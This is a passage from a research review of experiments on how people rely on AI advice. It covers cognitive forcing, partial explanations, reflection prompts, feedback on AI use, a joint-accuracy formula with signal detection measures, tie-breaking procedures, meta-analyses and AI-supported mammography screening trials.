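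Some direct evidence supports parts of the argument. The chatbot can change what people ask, at least within one session, as it did for the participants who let its follow-up questions steer them. In Li and colleagues' experiment on judging incomes, people's confidence stayed closer to the AI's after they had stopped using it, though practice might explain part of that.

*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes software engineering students who relied more on AI as they understood their projects less, and who asked it for still more help when they got stuck. One student used AI for the unfamiliar parts of a project, but it "started changing a ton of things at once", which made it hard to tell whether it was on the right track. The program never worked as intended. These are students' own accounts, and a difficult project could have caused both the confusion and the reliance.

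A proper test would follow people over weeks or months, record their questions and confidence, and compare them with people randomly assigned to work without a chatbot.

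## Attempts to make people reflect more, and their costs

Researchers have tried to make people check AI advice more carefully at almost every stage of a decision.

| When it acts | Measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before work starts | Training | A course on common errors in diagnosis |
| Before the advice appears | A first answer, a delay or a checklist | A 30-second wait |
| While the person reads the advice | A partial explanation or a withheld answer | A calculation without its last line |
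| After the person has read it | Questions put back to the user | A quiz on what the AI's plan assumes |
| Between tasks | Feedback on the person's own use of AI | A note on how much of the work the AI did |

Overreliance can fall because people accept less advice, whether right or wrong, without getting any better at telling the two apart.

### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing means making people think before they can see or accept advice. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where doctors use checklists, pause for "diagnostic time-outs" or have to rule out an alternative diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice. They suspected that people rarely study each explanation an AI gives, and instead form a general opinion of how good the AI is.

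The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained how each compared on carbohydrates and flavour. For a quarter of the meals, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

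In the ordinary designs, the AI's suggestion appeared at once. In the three forcing designs, participants either answered first and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. The table shows how well participants chose the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
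| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people using a forcing design found the right ingredient more than three times as often as people using an ordinary design, but they still did much worse than people who had no AI.

Across all meals, forcing made no significant difference. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and 67% with forcing. Forcing therefore gained them 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong and lost them about 5 on the rest, and these effects nearly cancel out. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) also points out that forcing made people rely less on correct predictions.

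Forcing did seem to help people tell the AI's correct suggestions from its wrong ones. If it had only made them more stubborn, they would have lost at least as much accuracy on the correct suggestions as they gained on the wrong ones. Even so, forcing would make people less accurate overall if the AI were right more than about 80% of the time. That threshold is rough because the 5-point loss is estimated from rounded averages.

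The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show whether giving a first answer works better than waiting. The effect of forcing was also weaker for the complete answer (both the ingredient and its replacement). People followed the AI's wrong suggestion for the complete answer 26% of the time with forcing and 30% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

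The ratings in this experiment give only modest support to the finding researchers often cite it for, that people dislike the designs that work best. On a five-point scale, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64) but not more demanding (2.84 against 2.86). Their trust in the AI and their wish to use the system were slightly lower, but not significantly. The better evidence is that people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. But this correlation may arise because people who notice an AI's mistakes have good reason to trust it less.

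Buçinca and colleagues also tested whether the benefit depended on "need for cognition", a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of complete answers that were correct from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait, and from 3% to 6% among people low in it. Only the first increase was significant. The researchers worry that such designs mainly help people who already have an advantage. However, the two groups improved about equally at finding the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%.

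*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among participants low in need for cognition. This may be because rereading a patient's file is less likely to reveal whether he will become violent than looking again at a plate of food is to reveal an ingredient such as potatoes.

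### Withholding part of the advice

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), Bo, Wan and Anderson counted separately how often people accepted correct advice and how often they rejected wrong advice. About 400 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated quantities, such as a number of chickpeas. Everyone gave a first answer before seeing advice from GPT-4o, so the experiment tested what other measures add to answering first. Half of the advice was wrong.

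One group saw the plain advice, and another saw it with a reminder to verify it. A third saw it with the words the model was unsure of highlighted. The fourth had to work out the model's answer from its reasoning. These are the results for logic questions on which the advice differed from the person's first answer:

| | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% |
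| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Answer withheld | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting mostly made people accept less advice overall. Acceptance fell by 18 points for wrong advice and 14 points for correct advice, although the second drop was not significant. Withholding the answer looks somewhat better, with drops of 19 points for wrong advice and 8 points for correct advice, but the improvement in people's ability to tell the two apart was not significant either.

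Only the reminder raised both figures. Its improvement in discrimination was significant (p = 0.04), but this was the only one of twelve such comparisons in the study to reach significance, so it may well be due to chance. The reminder did not significantly improve discrimination on the estimates. Bo and colleagues also expect people to start ignoring a warning that never changes.

For the estimates, the researchers withheld the answer by removing the last step of the calculation. Fewer people moved towards good advice than when they saw plain advice (67% against 91%), and fewer moved towards bad advice (57% against 85%). People had become less willing to use advice, whether good or bad. They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had taken over their first answer.

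Withholding part of an explanation has had mixed results too. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025), 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Each person received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with none, but full explanations reduced it more. These results cover only wrong suggestions, so they do not show whether people also rejected more of the correct ones.

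Vasconcelos and colleagues offer a plausible reason why full explanations did better. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit, and that forcing works by changing that effort. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. If the explanation of a route lists every distance, a person can check the route by adding them up, and leaving some distances out makes checking harder.

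People also seem to check AI advice more when they feel able to. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, reports that participants in the partial-explanation study engaged with the forcing when they felt capable of working out the answer themselves, and relied on the AI when they did not. Relying on the AI in those cases is often sensible, but it means that forcing does little when people depend on the AI most.

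### Questions put back to the user

Some systems, sometimes called reflection machines by researchers, question the user's reasoning instead of giving an answer. Others give an answer and then ask about it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested the second kind on 214 people, who reviewed five AI-written documents, such as an analysis of product reviews. For each document, the AI had made a plan and then written a draft from it. The researchers had planted an error, such as a missing step, in each of three plans and carried it over into the draft.

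After a first look at the plan, one group answered quiz questions about the assumptions behind its steps. A second group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third did both, and a fourth got no questions.

People who answered the assumptions questions missed the planted errors least often, and people who answered the what-if questions missed them most often (p = 0.008). The assumptions group was also the least likely to reject a sound draft, though not significantly so. Neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions, so these results don't show that the assumptions questions made people better at telling sound drafts from flawed ones.

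The paper's statistical model, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, reverses the raw ranking. In the model, the odds of a correct judgment were 55% lower in the assumptions group than in the group without questions. The model also estimates that people did better on the documents with errors, although the raw figures show they did worse. The model may have counted correct judgments as wrong and wrong ones as correct. If so, the assumptions questions would look better than the raw comparison suggests. As it stands, the study is weak evidence that the questions helped.

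Participants found two sets of questions more helpful than one, though using both was no more effective. Overall workload ratings did not differ significantly between the four groups. In separate interviews with 12 people, one said the what-if questions "interrupted my thought process". But the questions got people to look at plans and source documents they had skipped.

Questions can also make work feel easier. In *Stop Writing for Me* (2026), actors wrote about their characters with an AI that asked questions but did not write for them. They reported a lower mental burden and more motivation than without it. But there is no correct reading of a character, so the study cannot show whether the questions improved judgment of advice.

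Persistent questioning may do harm. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial in which people reflected on their own lives with an AI agent over several days. The agent asked for a decision at each step, and asked again if they hesitated. The more often it asked, the more doubt people felt at the end. Hesitant people would get more of these requests, so their doubts may have come first. But people who answered the same questions in a journal suffered no such harm, which suggests that the agent's insistence was part of the problem. The researchers recommend asking once and accepting "I'm not sure" as an answer.

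### Training

Training people in advance would avoid interrupting them, but Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that making doctors stop and think as they decide improves diagnosis more than teaching them about common errors.

In *The Metacognition Paradox*, Forshaw cites more encouraging evidence from education, where training in metacognitive strategies improves learning. She also cites a field experiment with 250 employees, in which generative AI made people more creative if they already had strong metacognitive strategies. The experiment did not test whether training others in those strategies would give them the same benefit.

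Teaching people about AI may not be enough either. Forshaw cites a study in which people who knew more about AI were more confident in their performance but judged it less accurately. When Fügener and colleagues taught people a rule for delegating to an AI, they delegated far more but were not significantly more accurate. None of this evidence shows that training helps people tell good AI advice from bad.

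### Feedback on how people use AI

*Designing Against Deskilling* tests a different approach, which is to show people how they have been using an AI and let them decide what to do about it. In August 2026, 704 British adults practised ten fraction arithmetic problems and then took a six-question test without help. While practising, most could use a language model that gave hints by default and the complete answer only if they asked for it.

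Some participants received written feedback after each practice problem. It described how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their own practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding on the next problems. A chart placed the problem on a scale from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". The feedback included no advice on how much help to ask for.

Other participants could earn points for working independently. A correct answer was worth 10 points if they had used only hints or no help, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer. Another group got both the feedback and the points.

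| | Participants | Problems on which they asked for the complete answer | Correct on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 139 | 10% | 64% |

People in the two feedback groups combined asked for the complete answer on about 12% of problems, compared with about 17% in the other two AI groups. They also scored about 5 points higher on the test. The use of points had no significant effect on either outcome.

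Both effects of the feedback were significant, but the researchers tested only for changes in the direction they had predicted. Both fall just short of significance in the more usual two-sided test. Compared with people who had practised without AI, the feedback groups did no better and the AI-only group did not do significantly worse. So the feedback may have protected people from a loss, but the experiment does not clearly show that practising with AI and no feedback caused one.

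The share of people who asked for a complete answer at least once was about the same with feedback (38.2%) as with the AI alone (39.4%). But after asking for one complete answer, people with feedback were less likely to ask for another on the next problem (55.9% of the time, compared with 69.7% without feedback). The feedback did not make people detectably better at predicting their scores or at telling which of their answers were right, so in Nelson and Narens' terms, it changed control without measurably improving monitoring.

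The experiment does not show whether such feedback helps people spot bad advice, because the assistant was built to give correct answers. The feedback led people to accept less of the assistant's good help, which is useful when the goal is to practise but could be a mistake for someone who only needs the right answer.

### What reflection costs

How much a measure slows people down depends on how long the task takes without it. In the German screening programme, radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on a scan tagged as normal, so a 30-second wait would nearly triple that time unless they read the scan while waiting. The same wait would matter much less for highly suspicious scans, which took far longer to read. It would therefore make sense to force reflection only in cases where a mistake is likely or would be serious, though this depends on the software flagging the right cases.

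Attempts to make people reflect more seem to require less extra mental effort than people often assume. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, participants rated forcing as no more demanding, and in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, the questions about assumptions did not significantly raise the workload. In the fractions experiment, people who got feedback reported less effort than people who got points. Designers may be able to prompt reflection without demanding much more effort, or many participants may not have thought much harder.

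It is harder to tell whether people would put up with these measures, because paid participants in an experiment cannot switch to a faster tool. The psychologist Giuseppe Riva, interviewed for *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM, expects consumers to abandon systems that make them think, even when the thinking would help. He believes professionals in medicine or law may be more willing to accept such systems. These are opinions, but *Designing Against Deskilling* cites some evidence on students. Some get around limits on an AI tutor when an unrestricted assistant is available, and withholding answers can discourage weaker students and make them depend more on the system.

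Employers may be less patient than users with questions that prompt reflection. De Jong points out that a professional who makes many decisions a day has little time to reflect on each, and that a company may prefer a rival tool without the questions. The experts interviewed for *Conceptualising Reflective Use* (2026) also named time pressure and anxiety among the barriers to reflecting on AI output.

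One way to reduce all these costs is to intervene only when a particular user seems to need it. *Communications of the ACM* describes a system from the Harvard group behind *To Trust or to Think* that used probe questions to estimate how much a person would rely on the AI, and intervened more with those likely to rely on it heavily. De Jong fairly objects that such a system has to judge the professional's competence. Experts may find this assessment tedious or insulting, and a novice gets too little help if the system underestimates how much she needs.

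### Whether the effects last

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, usually an hour or less. De Jong argues that this makes them a poor guide to the workplace. People who see the same prompt every day may learn to answer it without thinking, as they dismiss repeated security warnings. Forshaw proposes that AI tools should ask for the user's view first and pause at decision points. She has not yet tested these proposals, and she concedes that such steps can become a formality when they are predictable.

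De Jong also worries that a professional who reflects only when the software prompts her may lose the habit of reflecting unprompted. If her employer then changes the software, she will have neither the prompts nor the habit. Repeated prompts might instead teach people to question themselves. The actors in *Stop Writing for Me* reported that they still recalled the AI's questions or came up with similar ones after they stopped using it. But their average rating was 4.87 out of 7, not far above the midpoint, and it relied on their own impressions.

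Most longer studies do not test whether people can still reason well without the AI. De Jong describes work by Kahr and colleagues that tracks how trust in AI and reliance on it develop over repeated legal decisions and among logistics professionals. A study by Riedl and Bogert comes closer. Chess players used AI feedback over time, and whether they improved or stagnated depended on how they engaged with it. The players chose how to use the feedback, though, so the more determined ones may have improved for other reasons.

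There is some evidence that unreflective use of AI can weaken skills. *Designing Against Deskilling* cites a study by Budzyń and colleagues in which experienced doctors, after months of working with AI, found fewer adenomas (growths in the bowel that can become cancerous) in examinations without it than they had before. The study was observational, so other changes over those months could have contributed.

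Bastani and colleagues' field experiment, cited in the same paper, is better evidence because it had a control group. High-school students who practised mathematics with unrestricted ChatGPT did better during practice but worse in a later exam without it, and did not realise their performance had dropped. A version that gave hints instead of direct solutions prevented the loss, but did not raise exam scores above those of students who had practised without AI. Because this version worked by restricting the AI, the experiment provides little evidence on whether prompting people to reflect protects their skills.

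To find out whether reflection prompts become a formality or something people depend on, researchers would have to randomly assign professionals to work with or without them for several months, then remove both the prompts and the AI. They could then measure how accurate people were on their own and whether they still checked their reasoning. If the prompts had become a formality, the two groups should perform about equally well. If people had come to depend on them, the group that had used prompts should check its reasoning less than the group that had not.

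## How accurate scrutiny must be to improve on the AI

Reflecting on AI advice takes time, and it improves decisions only if people then accept correct advice and reject wrong advice often enough. How often depends on how accurate the people and the AI each are on their own. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for calculating this.

### The joint-accuracy formula

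Suppose a person makes yes-or-no decisions, forming an initial assessment of each case before she responds to the AI's answer. The formula has four ingredients:

- h is the share of cases she gets right on her own.
- a is the share the AI gets right.
- H is how often she accepts the AI's advice when it is right and she was wrong.
- F is how often she accepts the AI's advice when it is wrong and she was right.

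joint accuracy = ha + h(1 − a)(1 − F) + (1 − h)aH

Unlike the formula in *Beyond Accuracy*, which gives the best possible result, this one gives the result of whatever she actually does. If she is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, 100 cases divide up like this:

| | Cases | When she ends up right |
|---|---|---|
| Both are right: ha | 56 | Always |
| Only she is right: h(1 − a) | 14 | If she rejects the advice |
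| Only the AI is right: (1 − h)a | 24 | If she accepts the advice |
| Both are wrong: (1 − h)(1 − a) | 6 | Never |

Suppose she accepts 70% of the correct advice that contradicts her (H = 0.7) and 40% of the wrong advice (F = 0.4). She is then right in 56 + 8.4 + 16.8 = 81.2 cases, slightly more than the AI alone. If she accepts 60% of the wrong advice instead, she is right in only 78.4 cases and would have done better to use the AI's answers unchecked.

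To beat the AI, she has to save more cases by rejecting wrong advice than she spoils by rejecting correct advice. She spoils 7.2 cases in both versions of the example, but saves 8.4 in the first and 5.6 in the second.

The formula assumes that she keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees with her, which is close to what people do. It also assumes, much less realistically, that her errors and the AI's are independent. It counts all errors equally, although missing a cancer is usually worse than recalling a healthy woman.

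### Discrimination and bias

Two people can accept the same amount of advice but differ in how well they choose which advice to accept. Berger and colleagues separate the two using signal detection theory, a framework for studying how people pick out a faint signal (here, correct advice) from noise.

discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Discrimination is zero if a person accepts wrong advice as often as correct advice, and it rises as the two rates move apart. Bias is negative if she tends to accept advice whatever its quality, and positive if she tends to reject it.

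In the example, d′ is 0.78 when she accepts 40% of the wrong advice and 0.27 when she accepts 60%. A general warning about AI might lower H and F together, which would change her bias but not her d′.

A person should lean towards accepting the AI's advice when the AI is more accurate than she is, and towards rejecting it when she is more accurate. With a d′ of 0.78, the person in the example would do best to accept 86% of the correct advice and 62% of the wrong advice, for a joint accuracy of 82.0%. This bias towards acceptance helps, even though it means accepting more wrong advice, because the AI is right in 24 of their 38 disagreements.

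### Why a better AI is harder to improve on

If the AI is right 95% of the time and the person still 70%, she is right and the AI wrong in only 3.5 cases out of 100. The AI is right and she is wrong in 28.5. Even if she rejects every piece of wrong advice, she can afford to reject no more than 3.5 of those 28.5 pieces of correct advice, so H has to be above about 0.88. The same calculation for other AIs gives these results:

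| AI accuracy | Most she could add to it | H she needs if she rejects all wrong advice | Most she could add with a d′ of 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 points | 0.42 | 2.0 points |
| 90% | 7 points | 0.74 | 0.2 points |
| 95% | 3.5 points | 0.88 | Less than 0.01 points |
| 99% | 0.7 points | 0.98 | Almost nothing |

The last column assumes that she has the best possible bias. In theory, anyone who can tell right advice from wrong better than chance can improve on any imperfect AI by rejecting only the advice that looks most absurd. But with the 95% AI, this person's best policy is to accept about 99% of even the wrong advice, which would improve on the AI's accuracy by less than one case in 10,000. To gain one percentage point, she would need a d′ of about 1.9.

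These demands are lower for someone who is good at the task, because they come from the gap in accuracy between the person and the AI. A person who is right 90% of the time on her own could beat an AI that is right 95% of the time with an H of only 0.53, if she rejected all wrong advice. Learning more medicine may therefore improve a doctor's use of AI as much as any training in how to treat its advice.

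### Errors that people and AI share

If the cases an AI gets wrong are also hard for people, people can catch fewer of its mistakes than the formula implies. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) measured how many they could catch in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They collected answers from more than 420 people and from GPT-5-mini, by now a fairly weak model, to questions that tested knowledge, reading of long texts and detection of deception, among other things. In the main analysis, the AI was right on 68.9% of the questions, and most of the people who answered a question were right on 49.9%.

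People were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. If their errors had been independent, that share would have been around 15%. Choosing between the human answer and the AI's according to their stated confidence raised accuracy to just 69.3%, partly because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where its confidence was lowest. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions. Their accuracy did not improve significantly on questions the AI got wrong. Most participants were not experts in the subjects they were asked about, and specialists might have caught more mistakes.

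*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports that people's errors were more like the AI's when they had its help. People may therefore notice fewer of the AI's mistakes after seeing its answers than their unaided accuracy would suggest.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers often call accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice "appropriate reliance", but they disagree about how to measure it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three approaches.

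| Approach | Experiments | What researchers count |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 10 | Whether the final decision follows correct advice and departs from wrong advice |
| Appropriateness | 10 | What people do when they and the AI disagree and one of them is right |
| Dominance | 2 | Whether the AI's influence was helpful or harmful, including when it agreed with the person |

The traditional measure can count a person as relying fairly well on advice she never looked at. Suppose she is right 70% of the time and her errors are independent of the AI's. Her decisions will then match 70% of its correct advice and depart from 70% of its wrong advice. The measure can also attribute to the AI a mistake the person would have made anyway, as Shaw and Nave's measure of cognitive surrender does.

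The appropriateness approach avoids both by asking for the person's answer before she sees the advice. It uses two rates that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. Relative AI reliance is how often she switches to the right answer after being wrong, and relative self-reliance is how often she keeps her right answer when the AI is wrong. In yes-or-no decisions, these are H and 1 − F. The joint-accuracy formula uses both, so an experiment that reports only overreliance supplies half of what is needed.

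Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice can change how they treat that advice. Of the 22 experiments, 20 used this order and 20 tested laypeople, so their figures may not apply to professionals who see the AI's answer straight away.

### How people respond to advice in practice

Berger and colleagues estimated H and F from ten existing datasets, which cover more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. In some datasets, doctors judged skin lesions or growths in the bowel. In others, people looked for fake videos, false headlines or invented hotel reviews, or predicted whether an offender would be arrested again.

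On average, people and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. Disagreements in which the AI was right made up 21% of all cases, and those in which it was wrong made up 13%. When they disagreed with the AI, people accepted only 34% of its correct advice (H = 0.34) and accepted 20% of its wrong advice (F = 0.20). The formula then gives a d′ of about 0.43 and a bias of about 0.63, which is clearly positive because people mostly kept their own answers.

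Per 100 cases, people got about 10 right by rejecting wrong advice and about 14 wrong by rejecting correct advice, so the AI alone would have got about 4 more right. This average is rough because it covers very different tasks, and in some datasets people with advice beat the AI. Several of the AIs were also old or weak, including one that judged headlines and was right only 52% of the time.

Differences in setup may explain why people were more reluctant here than in the experiments in which they followed wrong advice most of the time. Many of the people in Berger and colleagues' datasets had already given their own answer, which tends to make people less willing to follow advice, and they could not question a fluent chatbot. For some datasets, the researchers also had to infer H and F by comparing people who had advice with others who did not.

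### Letting another person break ties

Berger and colleagues propose replacing advice with a hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also has not seen the AI's answer, decides. Nobody has to judge whether the AI is right, so success depends on how good people are at the task itself.

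If all errors are independent and both people have accuracy h, the formula becomes

accuracy = ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah

With h = 0.7 and a = 0.8, accuracy is 82.6% with a tie-breaker who is right 70% of the time, against 81.2% for the person with a d′ of 0.78. The tie-breaker sides with the AI in 70% of the disagreements where the AI is right and 30% of those where it is wrong. Someone receiving advice would need a d′ of about 1.05 and no bias to match that.

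To test the idea, the researchers recombined answers that people had given without AI. The procedure did better than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 points overall. Weaker performers gained the most, 8 points, compared with 1.9 for the strongest. Of 16 versions of advice that came with explanations, the procedure was more accurate than 11, about equal to 2 and less accurate than 3. Those 3 all came from the task of spotting invented hotel reviews, where people on their own were right 51% of the time and a human tie-breaker was little better than chance.

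The tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, twice as often as people who received advice. But they rejected its answer in only 47% of the disagreements where it was wrong. If errors were independent, the two figures would be the same, so the gap is further evidence that people and AI find the same cases hard.

Berger and colleagues conclude that people who receive advice do worse because they are poor at telling good advice from bad and take too little of it. On these averages, the second reason matters more. The tie-breakers' choices correspond to a d′ of about 0.48, barely above the 0.43 of people with advice. The tie-breakers did better mainly because they agreed more often with the AI, which was usually right. If people with advice had accepted it as often as the tie-breakers agreed with it, they would have done nearly as well without involving anyone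 else.

The comparison also favors the tree, which uses two people for every disagreement while advice uses one. A hospital that could afford the extra reader might instead give both readers advice. Because the researchers simulated the procedure, none of the tie-breakers knew that they were settling a dispute. Knowing this might have made them more careful or more anxious.

The procedure needs another person to break the tie in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Berger and colleagues suggest saving senior experts for this role, since they would see only the contested cases. If the tie-breaker is weak, the procedure can perform worse than AI advice.

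Tie-breaking still requires very accurate people when the AI is very accurate. According to the formula, two people of equal ability improve on an 80% AI if each is right more than 67% of the time. The threshold rises to 81% for a 95% AI and 91% for a 99% AI. Across the ten datasets, tie-breakers corrected the AI in about 6 cases in 100 and wrongly overruled it in about 6, so the procedure was roughly as accurate as the AI alone.

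### Meta-analyses of people working with AI

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with non-generative AI. They measured differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes losses on decision tasks, gains on content creation, and no overall effect in the studies from 2022–23.

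In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) report a new meta-analysis that covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with their old one. AI agents searched for papers, selected them and extracted the numbers. The latest run, from October 2026, includes 1,955 results from 420 papers.

| Compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

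The 2026 loss shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments, but remains significant. Checks on the agents' work were small, and an agent built on a different model agreed with 83% to 90% of their decisions about which papers to include. Only 171 of the 1,955 results include a measurement of the AI alone, so the rest can show that AI helps people but not that people improve on the AI.

The average combines two opposite results, which the joint-accuracy formula helps to explain. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, in the 2024 meta-analysis, the combination beat both members when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46) and fell short of the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). People who keep most of their own answers, like those in Berger and colleagues' datasets, would produce this pattern. With an H of 0.34, an F of 0.20 and an AI that is right 77% of the time, the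 formula implies that a pair beats both its members only if the person alone is right between about 73% and 85% of the time, a range that extends further above the AI's accuracy than below it. Below that range, she rejects too much good advice. Above it, even the little wrong advice she accepts does more harm than the correct advice does good.

In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different subtasks. This agrees with Fügener and colleagues' finding that an AI gained a lot by delegating to people. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the 2026 result as exploratory because they did not correct for the number of comparisons they made, and because experiments with divided work may have differed from the others in many ways.

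### The Swedish mammography trial

A trial in Sweden is among the best evidence that AI and radiologists can do better than radiologists alone. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every scan. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* that screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it (p = 0.031). Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference could be due to chance.

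Besides giving advice, the AI determined how many radiologists read each scan. It scored every scan from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total, and one radiologist read the rest. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that this cut the number of readings by 44%.

Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scans scored 8 or higher, the software also marked suspicious spots. These marks were initially hidden, and radiologists were told to turn them on only after reading the scan. This resembles the designs that ask for an answer before showing advice, but a radiologist who already knows that a scan scored 10 is not forming an independent opinion.

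Lång, Josefsson and colleagues wanted the AI's score to influence radiologists. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, they write that they aimed "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected that radiologists who knew how common cancer was in each risk group would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk scans and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. In signal detection terms, the score shifts a reader's bias from scan to scan, usually in the right direction. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, screening found 6 cancers in about 30,500 scans scored 1 to 7, and 208 in about 2,900 scans scored 10.

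Radiologists were told to recall women whose scans the software placed in the top 1% for risk, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. In the first 40,000 women, they recalled 189 of 490 and found cancer in 136. Recalling the other 301 would have raised the total number of recalls by about a third. Hernström and colleagues take this as a sign of how important the radiologists' final decision was. The radiologists did reject much of the software's advice, and the low rate of false alarms suggests that they were often right to.

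But the trial provides little evidence about reflection. It compared two whole procedures, so the gain could come from the scores, the marks, the concentration of double reading on risky scans, or all three. The researchers did not record what radiologists thought before they saw the marks, so nobody can calculate H or F. The trial also had no group whose scans were read by the AI alone, so it cannot show that the radiologists improved on the AI. Lång and colleagues also warn that radiologists could rely too much on the AI over time if studies show it to be safe.

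Radiologists judged scans more independently in another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, they did not see the AI's results, and scans above a set risk score went to a consensus meeting even if no radiologist had flagged them. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist with AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and the AI alone about 2% fewer. By the study's standard, neither was worse than two radiologists.

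The best way to combine human readers and AI in screening is unclear. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, found that using AI to sort scans kept cancer detection about the same and reduced recalls by 11%. When AI replaced one reader, detection was also about the same, but the change in recalls ranged from a modest fall to a 90% rise. The large rises came from programmes that recalled a patient if either reader gave a positive result. How a programme settles disagreements therefore matters a great deal, even when the readers judge independently.

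### Purposes other than accuracy

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that a person who adds nothing to an AI's accuracy may still have a reason to review its decisions. They object to using complementarity, in which a person and an AI together outperform either alone, as the sole standard for working with AI. A poor doctor and a poor AI can meet that standard by doing slightly better together, even if they still do badly. A team can also meet it on average while making more errors for one group of patients, or while wearing out the people who have to monitor the AI.

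Ferrario and colleagues would use past complementarity as one sign that a way of working is reliable, alongside others such as fairness, legal compliance and clear accountability. This would help patients, managers and regulators decide whether to accept a result that they cannot check themselves. Berger and colleagues likewise start from the premise that a human expert can bear legal and ethical responsibility for a decision and an algorithm can't.

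Their reply justifies keeping a person involved, but it does not make accuracy less important. If a doctor's review makes decisions worse than the AI's, patients suffer extra mistakes for the sake of accountability, and the hospital should at least know how many. Responsibility also means less if she cannot tell which advice to reject, since she will then answer for errors she could hardly have caught. Ferrario and colleagues themselves want researchers to weigh any gain in accuracy against the time and effort it takes, because a design that depends on constant vigilance may only move the burden onto its users.
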